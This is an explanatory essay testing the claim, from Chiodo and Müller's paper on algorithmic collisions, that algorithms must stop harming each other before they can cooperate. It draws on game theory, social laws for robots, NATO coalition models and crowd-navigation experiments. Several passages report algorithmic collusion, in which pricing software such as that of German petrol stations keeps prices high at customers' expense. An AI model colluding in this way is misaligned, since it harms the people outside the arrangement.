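# Must algorithms stop harming each other before they can cooperate? The argument and the evidence from multi-agent failures

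## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An algorithmic collision is a harmful interaction between automated systems that each do the job their designers gave them. Suppose two self-driving cars from different manufacturers approach each other head-on. One is programmed to veer left in an emergency and the other to veer right, and because they face opposite ways, they swerve into the same space. They would have avoided each other if both had veered left or both had veered right. Similar encounters can happen wherever software from separate teams acts on a shared environment, such as a financial market, power grid or communication network.

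Chiodo and Müller (May 2025) use the two cars as their first example in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*. Maurice Chiodo is a mathematician at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Dennis Müller works at the University of Cologne's Institute of Mathematics Education. Much of their paper is about regulation, but in a passage on research into cooperation between AI systems, they make the general claim that two algorithms must learn to avoid working against each other before they can work with each other. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) returns to the cars and asks developers to detect, dampen and prevent collisions, but does not repeat that claim.

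If the claim is right, teaching algorithms to bargain and make agreements is premature while they still collide. Whether the claim is right depends heavily on what "collide", "cooperate" and "first" mean.

### Algorithms, collisions and cooperation

An algorithm here means any automated procedure that acts on its surroundings. The term covers both a two-line rule that reprices a book every night and a language-model agent, which is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and taking actions. Chiodo and Müller prefer this broad definition because even very simple procedures can produce chaotic results when they interact.

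Most algorithms use local optimisation, which means they choose what is best by their own objective and do not count the effect on others. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a possible failure in a telecommunications network. When traffic suddenly rises, one controller changes the routing, another allocates more computing resources and a third adjusts the radio capacity. Each response is sensible, but it also changes the conditions that the other controllers are measuring, so they respond again and the network may oscillate. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which each algorithm's output becomes another's input and the effect grows or shrinks with every round.

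A collision is an interaction that leaves the algorithms involved, or those they act for, worse off when none of them aimed at that result. Physical crashes are one kind. The definition includes those the algorithms act for because when pricing rules collide, for example, the sellers lose the money. It excludes sabotage, such as a program disabling a rival on purpose, because the harm is intended.

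Mutual harm is an outcome worse for every party than another outcome they could have reached together. The definition does not depend on what anyone intended or foresaw. Two shops in a price war may both foresee their losses and still be unable to stop, so those losses are mutual harm but not an accident. Many collisions, including the one between the two cars, are also mutual harm.

Cooperation means acting jointly so that every party does better than it would alone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which laid out a research programme under that name, describes problems of cooperation as ones in which agents seek ways to improve their joint welfare. This description includes attempts that fail. The first definition is stricter because it requires every party to do better, which one can check by comparing each party's result with what it would have got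 alone.

Collusion is cooperation between algorithms that harms people outside the arrangement, as when two pricing programs keep prices high and customers pay more. This makes it nearly the opposite of collision. Chiodo and Müller separate the two words in a footnote, but the same footnote classes collusion as one way of colliding. Under that definition, their claim that algorithms must stop colliding before they can cooperate would fail on vocabulary alone, because colluding algorithms already cooperate, quite successfully from their owners' point of view. The claim can be judged more fairly if "collision" covers only harm to the parties themselves.

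### Three types of failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, provides the standard classification of failures between AI systems. It sorts them by whether the parties' goals agree and whether their cooperation would be desirable.

Miscoordination occurs when agents fail to cooperate even though they share a goal. Hammond and colleagues ran a small driving experiment with GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. They trained one copy on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both copies had the same goal, and each had learned a good rule for achieving it.

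Conflict is a failure to cooperate that arises because the parties' goals differ, and it covers far more than fighting. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The user gains a little flexibility, but if everyone's assistant does the same, nobody can get a table. Formally, Hammond and colleagues count an outcome between parties with partly opposed goals as conflict if it is not on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that at least one party could do better without another doing worse. This is slightly broader than mutual harm, which requires that every party could have done better.

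Collusion, the remaining type, is cooperation between agents that should not cooperate. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in local markets with two competitors. That estimate does not depend on finding a secret agreement, and software can learn from rivals' prices that high prices are profitable without one.

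A collision can come from miscoordination or from conflict, and the cause affects how it could be prevented. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, defines the difference precisely.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells the usual story. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Staying silent is called "cooperating" with the other prisoner, and confessing is called "defecting".

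A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and game theorists say that defecting "dominates" cooperating. The table is symmetric, so the same is true for B. Both defect, and each gets 1.

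This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The idea goes back to Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). We can find the equilibria here by checking each cell. At (3, 3), either player can get 5 by switching alone. At (0, 5), player A can switch and get 1 instead of 0, and at (5, 0), player B can do the same. At (1, 1), a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so this is the only equilibrium.

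Both players would nevertheless prefer 3, 3, where each would be two points better off. Taking turns does less well, because a player who alternates between 5 and 0 averages only 2.5. Mutual defection is therefore mutual harm in the strict sense, even though each player chose correctly by their own standards. Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random among their options, but he did not prove that equilibria are good for any of the players.

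How little the players need to know is easy to miss. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs. A does not have to guess what B wants or how B thinks. By the same token, telling A everything about B leaves the recommendation where it was. An agreement to stay silent does not change it either, unless something enforces the agreement, because each player still gains two points by breaking it while the other keeps to it. (All of this concerns a single meeting. If the same players expect to meet again, a threat to retaliate can change the calculation.)

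The two cars face a different problem from the prisoners, whose only equilibrium is a bad one. The cars pass safely if both veer left or both veer right. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, since neither car would do better by switching alone, but the cars have no way to settle on one. They lack a convention, which is a rule that works because everyone follows it, even though other rules would work equally well. Each car would follow the other's rule if it knew what the rule was.

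Not every equilibrium that harms the players should be fixed, since the players in the table may be shops and the people outside it their customers. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that learning algorithms which consistently avoid dominated options cannot keep prices high in a standard model of two competing sellers. They end at the competitive Nash equilibrium, which is bad for the sellers but good for their customers. The same paper notes that an ability to cooperate spontaneously would be highly desirable in navigation or network routing.

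The prisoner's dilemma is also not typical of all interaction. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of games with two players and two options each. There are 144 such games if they are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, and in the great majority the players have some interest in common. Cooperation is impossible only when whatever helps one player hurts the other, so the question of what must come before cooperation arises in all other cases.

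### What "prerequisite" can mean

Chiodo and Müller claim that avoidance is necessary for cooperation, meaning that algorithms cannot cooperate unless they have learned to avoid harming each other. Whether avoidance is also sufficient to produce cooperation is a separate question, so two delivery robots that keep clear of each other for years and never share a load are not a counterexample. A counterexample would be algorithms that cooperate without having learned to avoid harming each other.

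A variant of the prisoner's dilemma shows why avoidance is not sufficient for cooperation. Each player has a third option, staying out, and both receive 2 whenever either of them takes it. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either player can leave and get 2 instead of 1. But both staying out is now an equilibrium, because a player who comes back alone still gets 2. The players have stopped harming each other, but each gets one point less than they would by cooperating.

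Even as a claim about necessity, "they must first avoid colliding" has at least four readings.

The claim that algorithms must first stop harming each other in order to cooperate may be true by definition. If cooperation includes not harming the other party, no experiment could show algorithms cooperating while harming each other. Much depends on how one counts harm. Cooperation in the sense given above rules out a net loss for anyone, but it allows each party to do the other some damage if both still come out ahead. Such an arrangement would refute the stronger version of the claim, on which cooperation excludes all harm. The word "first" is also a problem, because Dafoe and colleagues count avoiding joint losses among the opportunities for cooperation, alongside achieving joint gains. On their usage, two algorithms that jointly avoid a loss are already cooperating, so avoiding that loss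 cannot be a step that comes before cooperation.

The claim may instead mean that cooperation cannot begin until harm has stopped. This reading is the easiest to refute with evidence, because one well-documented pair of algorithms that started to cooperate while still harming each other would be enough. The harm and the cooperation would have to occur in the same interaction. If two firms' programs shared a payment standard without trouble while their pricing rules harmed each other, a defender of the claim could fairly answer that these are separate interactions. A pair that stopped harming each other because they had begun to cooperate would also be a counterexample, since cooperation would have come first.

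On a third reading, the claim is that avoiding harm and cooperating draw on the same abilities, and that avoidance needs fewer of them, so whoever builds avoidance has built part of cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues list four things that help agents cooperate, which are understanding one another, communicating, making commitments that hold, and having institutions such as norms or laws. Perhaps avoidance needs only some understanding and a little communication. This could be false in two ways. First, avoidance might rest on something cooperation doesn't use. An automatic shut-off that trips when a program's own output changes too fast can stop a collision without detecting that another program exists. This is one-sided avoidance, which prevents a collision by changing only one party's behaviour. Second, avoidance might need as much as cooperation does. In the leader-follower scheme that *Aircraft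 Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes, one aircraft selects its manoeuvre and the other then selects a compatible one, which already requires a shared protocol and a way of settling who leads.

Finally, the claim may be advice that researchers and regulators should work on collisions before they work on cooperation. A comparison of effort and results could count against this advice, for instance by showing that an hour spent teaching algorithms to cooperate prevents more collisions than an hour spent on collisions directly. So could evidence that safeguards against collisions prevent cooperation, as when a rule that keeps two algorithms apart at a payoff of 2 also keeps them from reaching 3. A single counterexample could not refute the advice. Even if the other readings all failed, it could still be sound because collisions were common and easy to prevent.

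## The case for preventing collisions first

Chiodo and Müller explain collisions with a story about a dinner party that one of them attended. In the host's culture, it is rude to let a guest's plate stand empty, and in one guest's culture, it is rude to leave food on the plate. The guest kept eating and the host kept bringing more until the author explained each person's custom to the other. Chiodo and Müller treat the customs as two algorithms for good manners that are each reasonable but together produce a never-ending meal.

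The paper discusses cooperation later, in only a few sentences. Written out in full, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Algorithms increasingly act in environments where neither they nor the people deploying them can tell which other algorithms are present.
2. Algorithms that cannot recognise each other or communicate may work against each other by accident, in ways that harm both.
3. To work with each other, two algorithms must first learn to avoid working against each other.
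4. Preventing collisions is therefore the fundamental step towards cooperation between algorithms.

Chiodo and Müller support the first premise, a factual claim, by pointing out that nobody keeps a comprehensive list of deployed algorithms. On social media, for example, people often discover only afterwards that several bots were interacting. The second premise is also plausible. The argument depends mostly on the third, which they don't defend separately. It sounds obvious because they describe cooperating as "working with" and colliding as "working against", and it is hard to see how anyone could work both with and against the same party in the same task. But that supports only the reading on which the premise is true by definition.

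The first two premises fit better with the reading that avoidance and cooperation draw on the same abilities. Chiodo and Müller say research on cooperative AI would help with collisions because it develops ways for systems to "identify and talk to" each other. If so, recognition and communication are useful for both, but this doesn't establish which should come first. In their example, research on cooperation helps prevent collisions, which makes it harder to read the argument as advice to study collisions first.

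The dinner party also suggests that recognition matters less than the premises imply. The host and the guest could see each other and were free to talk, but neither knew the other's rule. Either could have ended the meal without the other's help, the guest by leaving some food or the host by staying seated.

Chiodo and Müller call the first version of their work, from May 2025, an "early concept paper" and say they plan to add to it. Chiodo cites a second version, also dated 2025. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which both men co-wrote, includes a condition about goals that the original argument lacks. Chin and colleagues argue that to stay in control of a system with several parts, people need the parts' goals to be sufficiently aligned wherever the parts overlap. The original argument's second premise attributes collisions to ignorance alone, but the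 players in a prisoner's dilemma can know everything about each other and still end up with the worse outcome.

### Why collisions may be easier to prevent

Chiodo and Müller also give two practical reasons for optimism about preventing collisions, neither of which depends on the third premise. The first is that one party's safeguard can be enough, because a feedback loop stops if either side leaves it, whereas cooperation needs at least two participants. When two booksellers' programs drove the price of a book above $23 million, the problem ended when one seller switched its program off.

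The second reason is that the number of pairs of systems that could collide grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Each of N systems could meet N − 1 others, which makes N(N − 1)/2 pairs once duplicates are removed. Chiodo and Müller compare this to 20 people in a room who all shake hands with each other, which takes 190 handshakes. With 50 times as many systems, there would be about 2,500 times as many pairs. Similarly, halving the number of unsafe systems leaves only about a quarter of the unsafe pairs. Chiodo and Müller write that a world that has dealt with 70% of its systems will have dealt with 91% of its collisions.

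To get this figure, let p be the share of systems that have an effective safeguard. Suppose that a pair is dangerous only if neither member has one. When there are many systems, the share of dangerous pairs is then (1 − p)². With p = 0.7 this is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which leaves 91% of pairs safe. (With just 20 systems, the six without safeguards form 15 of the 190 pairs, so the exact figure is 92%.)

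The calculation assumes that a pair is safe if either member has the safeguard. If both members need it, the share of safe pairs is p², which can be much lower.

| Systems with a safeguard | Safe pairs if one safeguard is enough | Safe pairs if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 70% | 91% | 49% |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of mixed pairs, in which only one system has the safeguard. At 70% coverage, they make up 42% of all pairs. An automatic shut-off that breaks a feedback loop should work in these pairs, but a shared communication protocol will not, because both systems have to use it.

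Counting pairs also doesn't show how often systems meet. Chiodo and Müller acknowledge that the world's algorithms do not form a single block. Suppose the 20 systems work in four separate markets, with five in each. Ten pairs can then meet in each market, for a total of 40 instead of 190. Another five-system market would add ten more, so the number of pairs that can meet would grow in proportion to the number of systems, not its square.

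Collisions also differ in severity, yet two small pricing rules count as one pair, just as two systems that trade billions of dollars do. This difference in severity could strengthen the practical case, since a regulator who started with the most dangerous systems might prevent most of the harm long before reaching 70% of all systems.

A more serious omission is harm that no pair causes. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) is about risks that emerge only from the interaction of many AI agents. Suppose 20 programs share a server that can handle five large jobs at once, and each program waits for a quiet moment to start its job. If they all pick the same moment, the server fails, although no two of them could have overloaded it. If 14 of the programs then learn to avoid that moment and spread out their jobs, the number of pairs that start together falls by 92%. But the other six programs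 still start together and overload the server.

### Registers, licences and automatic cut-offs

Chiodo and Müller propose three tools for regulators and expect none to be sufficient alone. The first is a register of what each important algorithmic system does, who controls it, where it operates and how it behaves. They accept that registering everything is infeasible and that companies would object to disclosing trade secrets. So they would set thresholds for scale, impact and risk, which would place most of the burden on large companies. Smaller companies could consult the register without having to appear on it.

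They add that even a register of only government systems might help, since making 10% of systems visible would cut the number of interactions by 19%. Strictly, the 19% drop would be in the number of pairs in which both systems are hidden. In most of the pairs that the register improves, only one system is visible. The developer of the hidden system can look up the registered one, but the developer of the registered system still doesn't know what their system might meet.

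Several governments already run algorithm registers. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), China makes it illegal to deploy a system without a required filing number, while Britain relies on public bodies to report their own systems. Europe has no register for private-sector AI systems. Each Chinese entry contains little more than basic facts about a system's function and owner, but together the entries reveal a good deal about the structure of the country's AI industry. This is encouraging for Chiodo and Müller, who want an overview of the whole environment more than an audit of each system.

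*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) gives more reason for caution by raising doubts about which systems registers cover, how much they disclose about each one and whether they achieve their aims. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires a public database of high-risk systems but puts those for policing and border control in a non-public section. Even a complete list would not show a developer which systems will interact.

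The second proposal is to license the companies, directors and individual programmers who develop or deploy algorithms. Applicants would have to pass a test on safe development, and regulators could revoke the licence of anyone whose work caused serious harm. Chiodo and Müller see no strong reason to restrict licences to high-risk areas, because a licence costs little and would cover small operators whose work regulators would otherwise never notice.

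The third proposal is to require automatic cut-offs, which would slow or stop an algorithm when its behaviour changes suddenly. Chiodo and Müller compare them to the safety switches that cut off a home's electricity when they detect a fault. The cut-off has to be automatic because people react too slowly. It would only need to hold the problem back until someone could intervene, not solve it. As an example, they suggest a limit of $1 million of trades per minute at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software traded about $29 million per minute and lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

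Choosing the trigger will often be harder than it was there. Another of their examples is a self-driving car that starts to swerve sharply, but the car may be swerving because a child has run into the road. A cut-off that prevented that swerve would be worse than none, so cut-offs suit systems that can stop safely.

If these tools work, they support the claim as practical advice. Cut-offs in particular take little effort to add, need no agreement between rivals, and can work before anyone understands how to make algorithms cooperate. But they don't support the third premise, that algorithms must *learn* to avoid each other, because an algorithm with a cut-off has learned nothing about the other party.

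### Rules fixed in advance

Decades earlier, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered a version of this problem in which many people program robots that share a building. The robots' paths may cross, or one robot may remove an object that another needs. A single programmer could write code for all the robots, but this was unrealistic even in Shoham and Tennenholtz's own department at Stanford, which planned to have about 100 robots programmed by different people. The robots could instead negotiate whenever they got in each other's way, but they might then have to negotiate at every step.

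Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed "social laws", restrictions that every programmer accepts in advance. If all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiation or a central controller. Each robot can still pursue its own goals.

They tested the idea mathematically on a square grid with n rows and n columns, where each robot receives destinations at random times. Their first traffic law is for robots that cannot sense each other. Every robot must keep moving along the same closed route, which snakes through every point on the grid. The robots all move in the same direction at the same speed, so they cannot collide, and each reaches any destination within about n² steps. But the law is very inefficient. On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot whose destination is the point just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps.

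A second law does much better, but the robots must be able to detect others one step away. It creates a network of one-way main roads and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a journey that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n steps, so a journey of n steps takes at most about three times as long.

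These results are good evidence for the practical advice, since they show that designers can sometimes rule out collisions completely before the robots meet. They only partly support the idea that avoidance is an early stage of learning to cooperate. Avoidance does need fewer abilities here, because robots under the first law cannot detect one another. But following a law that their designers agreed on for them does nothing to help two robots lift a table together.

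Social laws also restrict robots and can be hard to design. A law that forbade all movement would prevent every collision, but a useful law has to leave robots enough freedom to reach their goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. However, designers need to find the law only once, and the problem becomes easier under certain restrictions.

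The more serious problem is that their guarantees assume everyone obeys. They left open what would happen if some robots did not, and Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that if agents have different designers, some laws might seem irrational to them. Chiodo and Müller worry about exactly this situation. It also lowers the share of safe pairs. If 70% of robots keep right and the others keep left, two robots meeting head-on pass safely only if both keep right (49% of pairs) or both keep left (9%), so 58% of pairs are safe, far below 91%. Partial adoption can even make things worse. If all the robots used to keep left and a regulator persuaded 10% of them to keep right, the share of pairs on course to collide would rise from zero to 18%.

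### Avoidance as a stage of working together

Military planners have put avoidance and cooperation in an explicit order. NATO SAS-065's *NATO NEC C2 Maturity Model* (2009) describes five ways the members of a coalition can relate to each other when nobody is in charge of them all, such as the armies, government agencies and charities that respond to an earthquake.

In the "conflicted" approach, each organisation acts alone and shares nothing. "De-conflicted" organisations divide up the work, for example by area, function or time, to avoid getting in each other's way. "Coordinated" organisations link their plans so that their actions reinforce each other, and "collaborative" ones develop a single shared plan. "Edge" organisations, at the top level, understand the situation and each other well enough to organise themselves without explicit direction.

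NATO SAS-065's *Description of Maturity Levels for NNEC C2*, a shorter paper by the same group, compares the results of these approaches with what the organisations could achieve separately. Conflicted organisations achieve less in total than they could separately because they interfere with each other. De-conflicted organisations can at best approach that separate total, and coordinated ones can exceed it. Avoiding harm therefore removes a loss, but producing a gain that no member could have achieved alone takes cooperation.

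The scheme strongly supports the reading that avoidance requires some of the same abilities as cooperation, but fewer. To become de-conflicted, organisations must identify possible conflicts and agree on boundaries, which takes only limited communication between a few people. To become coordinated, they also need some shared aims, links between their plans and a process for making those links. Each level of maturity includes the abilities of the levels below it, so a coalition that can coordinate can also de-conflict.

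However, that last point is part of how NATO SAS-065 define the levels, not a finding that coalitions always learn to keep apart before they learn to work together. The group checked its scheme against real cases, including peace operations in Bosnia and Kosovo and the responses to the Indian Ocean tsunami and Hurricane Katrina, but these were coalitions of people. The scheme also assumes that members are willing to share information, which competing companies' algorithms may not do.

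The exact boundary between de-conflicted and coordinated approaches is also difficult to define, as the 2009 report acknowledges. De-confliction already requires organisations to recognise each other, communicate and accept constraints on their actions, all of which are useful for cooperation too.

The best level also depends on the situation, and a higher one is not always better. Dividing up an area creates boundaries that are slow to change and that an enemy can target. In the first hours after a disaster, even the conflicted approach may be acceptable, because organising anything better would take too long. NATO SAS-085, a later research group, described maturity as the ability to move between approaches as the situation requires. On this view, a coalition that can collaborate may sometimes do better by keeping its members apart, so avoidance remains a useful skill after cooperation has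 begun.

### Harm and the terms of a bargain

Moral philosophy offers a different reason for preventing harm first. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to derive morality from bargains that rational people would make for their own benefit. Any such theory has to specify a starting point, meaning what each person has before bargaining begins, because this affects what each can demand. The economist James Buchanan used whatever results when people do not cooperate. The game theorist John Harsanyi used the position each party could threaten to impose on the other. Gauthier rejected both and argued that the starting point must exclude any advantage people have gained by making others worse off. He called this condition the "proviso", adapting John Locke's idea that people who take land for themselves must leave enough, and as good, for others.

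A small example shows why the starting point matters. Two farmers on the same river each earn 4 when neither interferes with the other. If they built a dam together, they would earn 12 in total, and they always divide the gain from working together equally. Starting from 4 each, they gain 4 from the dam, so each ends up with 6. But suppose the upstream farmer first diverts the water, which raises his income to 5 and cuts his neighbour's to 1. The dam now adds 6 to their joint income, or 3 each, so he ends up with 8 and his neighbour with 4. He earns 2 more than he would have without the diversion, and his neighbour is no better off than if they had never dealt with each other. Gauthier's proviso would require them to bargain from 4 each.

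The proviso is narrower than a ban on all harm. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that it prohibits making others worse off but does not require anyone to make them better off. It also allows harming someone when that is necessary to avoid becoming worse off oneself. Two shops in a price war could arguably both claim this exception, since each cuts its prices to avoid losing customers to the other. The proviso might therefore permit much mutual harm. It targets people who profit from harming others, whereas in a collision nobody intends the harm and the parties themselves lose.

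Of the four readings, Gauthier's argument best supports the one on which cooperation excludes harm by definition, provided that "cooperation" means cooperation on terms that everyone has reason to accept. It gives much less support to the idea that cooperation cannot begin until harm has stopped. The downstream farmer earns 1 while his neighbour diverts the water and would earn 4 under an agreement to build the dam, so he may well sign it despite his legitimate complaint about the terms.

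## The case that avoiding a collision is already cooperation

Chiodo and Müller place avoidance before cooperation. A rival view holds that avoidance cannot come first because it is a form of cooperation. Two parties on course to collide can often avoid colliding only if their choices fit together, and cooperating means fitting choices together for a shared benefit.

The view draws on game theory, on the study of international agreements and on experiments with robots.

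### Choosing a side of the road

Suppose a safe pass is worth 1 to each of the two cars approaching head-on, and a crash is worth 0.

| | B veers left | B veers right |
|---|---|---|
| A veers left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A veers right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. The payoffs favour neither of its two equilibria. If both cars pick a side at random, they crash half the time. Car B cannot improve on this by itself, because while A chooses at random, B faces the same odds on either side. This limits Chiodo and Müller's point that one party's safeguard can be enough. It can be enough if B can stop, or see which way A is going before choosing, but not if both cars must commit at the same moment.

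People often solve such problems without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called an option that stands out like this a focal point. It works only if the same option stands out to everyone, and separate design teams cannot assume that it will. In Hammond and colleagues' driving experiment, each model had an obvious side to pull over to, but the side differed between models.

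In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis argued that people follow a convention because they expect others to follow it and, given that expectation, want to do the same, even if nobody has promised to. Drivers who keep right are mostly looking after themselves, yet they pass each other safely every time. If each driver guessed which side to take, they would pass safely only half the time.

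Avoiding a collision meets half of the definition of cooperation, because every party does better than it would alone. The other half, acting jointly, is less clear. A driver who keeps right relies on other drivers and adjusts to them, but does nothing for their sake. Requiring a shared intention would exclude this case, but it would also exclude many algorithms that successfully divide up work, since simple programs have no intentions.

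### Shared aversions and shared interests

The political scientist Arthur Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, asked why independent states ever agree to decide things jointly, and found two kinds of situation in which they have reason to.

In a "dilemma of common aversions", the parties all want to avoid a particular outcome, and more than one equilibrium avoids it. They have to coordinate on one, and a convention such as driving on the right can help them do so. The convention is self-enforcing, because a driver who switches sides suffers at once without anyone having to punish him.

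In a "dilemma of common interests", the parties want a particular outcome, but their independent choices lead them to a worse one. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case, and trade policy is one of Stein's examples. A country can gain by restricting imports while other countries stay open, but when many countries did this in the 1930s, trade collapsed and incomes fell everywhere. To avoid the worse outcome, the parties need what Stein calls collaboration, which includes ways to detect cheating and make sure everyone complies.

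In *Realism, Liberalism, and Strategic Choice*, Stein later described both coordination and collaboration as kinds of international cooperation. If he is right, avoiding a shared bad outcome is already cooperation, not a stage on the way to it. Drivers who all keep right have solved their whole problem. Players in a prisoner's dilemma cannot start with a convention, because a convention selects among equilibria and their game has only one.

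The difficulty for Chiodo and Müller is especially clear in the prisoner's dilemma. When both players defect, they harm each other and receive a payoff of 1 each. The only outcome better for both is mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each. Unless they have another option, such as staying out of the game, they stop harming each other when they start to cooperate, not before.

But Stein's distinction also partly supports Chiodo and Müller. Coordination requires less of the parties than collaboration does, because it needs no monitoring or enforcement. This fits the reading that avoidance uses some, but not all, of the abilities that cooperation needs. The support extends only to collisions that a convention can prevent, which include the one between the two cars but not a price war.

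Stein also described situations that need no joint decision because each party gets what it most wants by choosing independently. Two delivery robots whose shortest routes never cross will avoid each other, but it would be odd to call that cooperation. So even on the rival view, avoidance can count as cooperation only when the parties' choices depend on each other.

### Chicken and the value of a signal

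The two drivers do not care which side they use, but drivers often care who gives way. Suppose two cars reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each driver can yield or keep going. Game theorists call this Chicken.

| | B yields | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one car dares and the other yields, and each car prefers a different one. If the cars have no way to settle who goes first, there is a third equilibrium in which both choose at random. To find it, let q be the probability that B dares. If A yields, it gets 6 with probability 1 − q and 2 with probability q, which averages 6 − 4q. If A dares, it gets 7 with probability 1 − q and 0 with probability q, which averages 7 − 7q. Choosing at random is optimal for A only when these averages are equal, which happens at q = 1/3. The same holds for B, so each car dares a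 third of the time. They crash in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of their meetings, and each averages about 4.67.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used these payoffs to show what a shared signal can add. A device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each car what to do. If a car is told to dare, the other has been told to yield, so the first gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by yielding. If a car is told to yield, the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so obeying brings an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, while daring would bring (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Neither car gains by disobeying, so they never crash, and each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

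This is a correlated equilibrium. Each player receives a recommendation that depends on a random event, and no player can gain by departing from its recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. A traffic light provides recommendations of this kind. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are statistically independent.

A slightly better signal recommends that both cars yield half the time and picks each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time, which raises the average to 5.25. The average cannot reach 6, because if the signal always recommended that both cars yield, each would know the other was about to yield and would dare instead. Stein points out in a footnote on Chicken that the parties could instead agree that both will yield, but they would need assurances against cheating. The same crash can therefore be prevented by either coordination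 or collaboration.

The rival view has trouble with a cruder signal, in which the device tosses a coin to decide which car goes first. The cars never crash and neither gains by disobeying, but each averages (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5, slightly less than the 4.67 it would average without the device. If cooperation requires every party to do better than it would alone, the cars have acted jointly to avoid collisions without cooperating.

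A signal also can't help players who would gain by ignoring it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Aumann considers a version in which two players would average more if a coin toss decided which of them exploited the other than if they both always cooperated. The arrangement fails because the player told to cooperate always gains by defecting.

Somebody also has to choose the signal. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that this choice can recreate the original problem. If two AI systems want different equilibria, any rule for selecting an equilibrium will favour one system, so they have to bargain about the rule. If they cannot agree, they need another rule for choosing between rules, and so on without end. Torges doubts that greater intelligence would solve this, because several ways of dividing a gain can be equally reasonable.

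Torges thinks systems from separate developers are especially likely to disagree, because each may have learned a different idea of a fair offer. He compares them to people from different cultures. In some experiments, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Average offers from Western students were usually 42–48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%.

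If Torges is right, avoiding a collision sometimes requires a successful bargain first, which reverses Chiodo and Müller's order. But his analysis includes an exception. When one party moves first and the other can see the move, the second party adapts because it gains nothing by refusing. On the bridge, if one car visibly commits to driving on, the other prevents the crash without any agreement. The first car then gets 7, while the second gets only 2.

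### Robots that froze

Robots moving through crowds provide a physical test of whether one party can do all the avoiding. Many programs that steer a robot through a crowd predict where each person will go and then look for a path that stays clear of everyone. In a dense crowd, no path qualifies as safe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours even though a way through usually exists. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

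In his thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argued that even perfect prediction of people's movements would not be enough to guide a robot well through a dense crowd. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, an accurate forecast of their present paths leaves no gap. The robot has to go all the way round, although the people would have let it through. The forecast omits the way people move aside for each other, which Trautman and Krause called "joint collision avoidance".

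Their alternative was to predict everyone's path together, including the robot's. The program starts with the likely paths of each person and of the robot. It then sharply lowers the probability of any combination in which two paths come too close at the same moment. In the most probable combination, everybody usually gives way a little. The robot takes the next step of its own path in that combination, observes what people do, and calculates again.

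In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot tried to travel six metres through the crowd. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. An operator then stopped the robot.

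| Steering method | Unsafe runs | Progress through the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 63% of 126 | Often crept along the walls |
| Predicts joint avoidance | 28% of 89 | Close to a human operator |
| Predicts joint avoidance and people's likely destinations | 19% of 108 | Close to a human operator |
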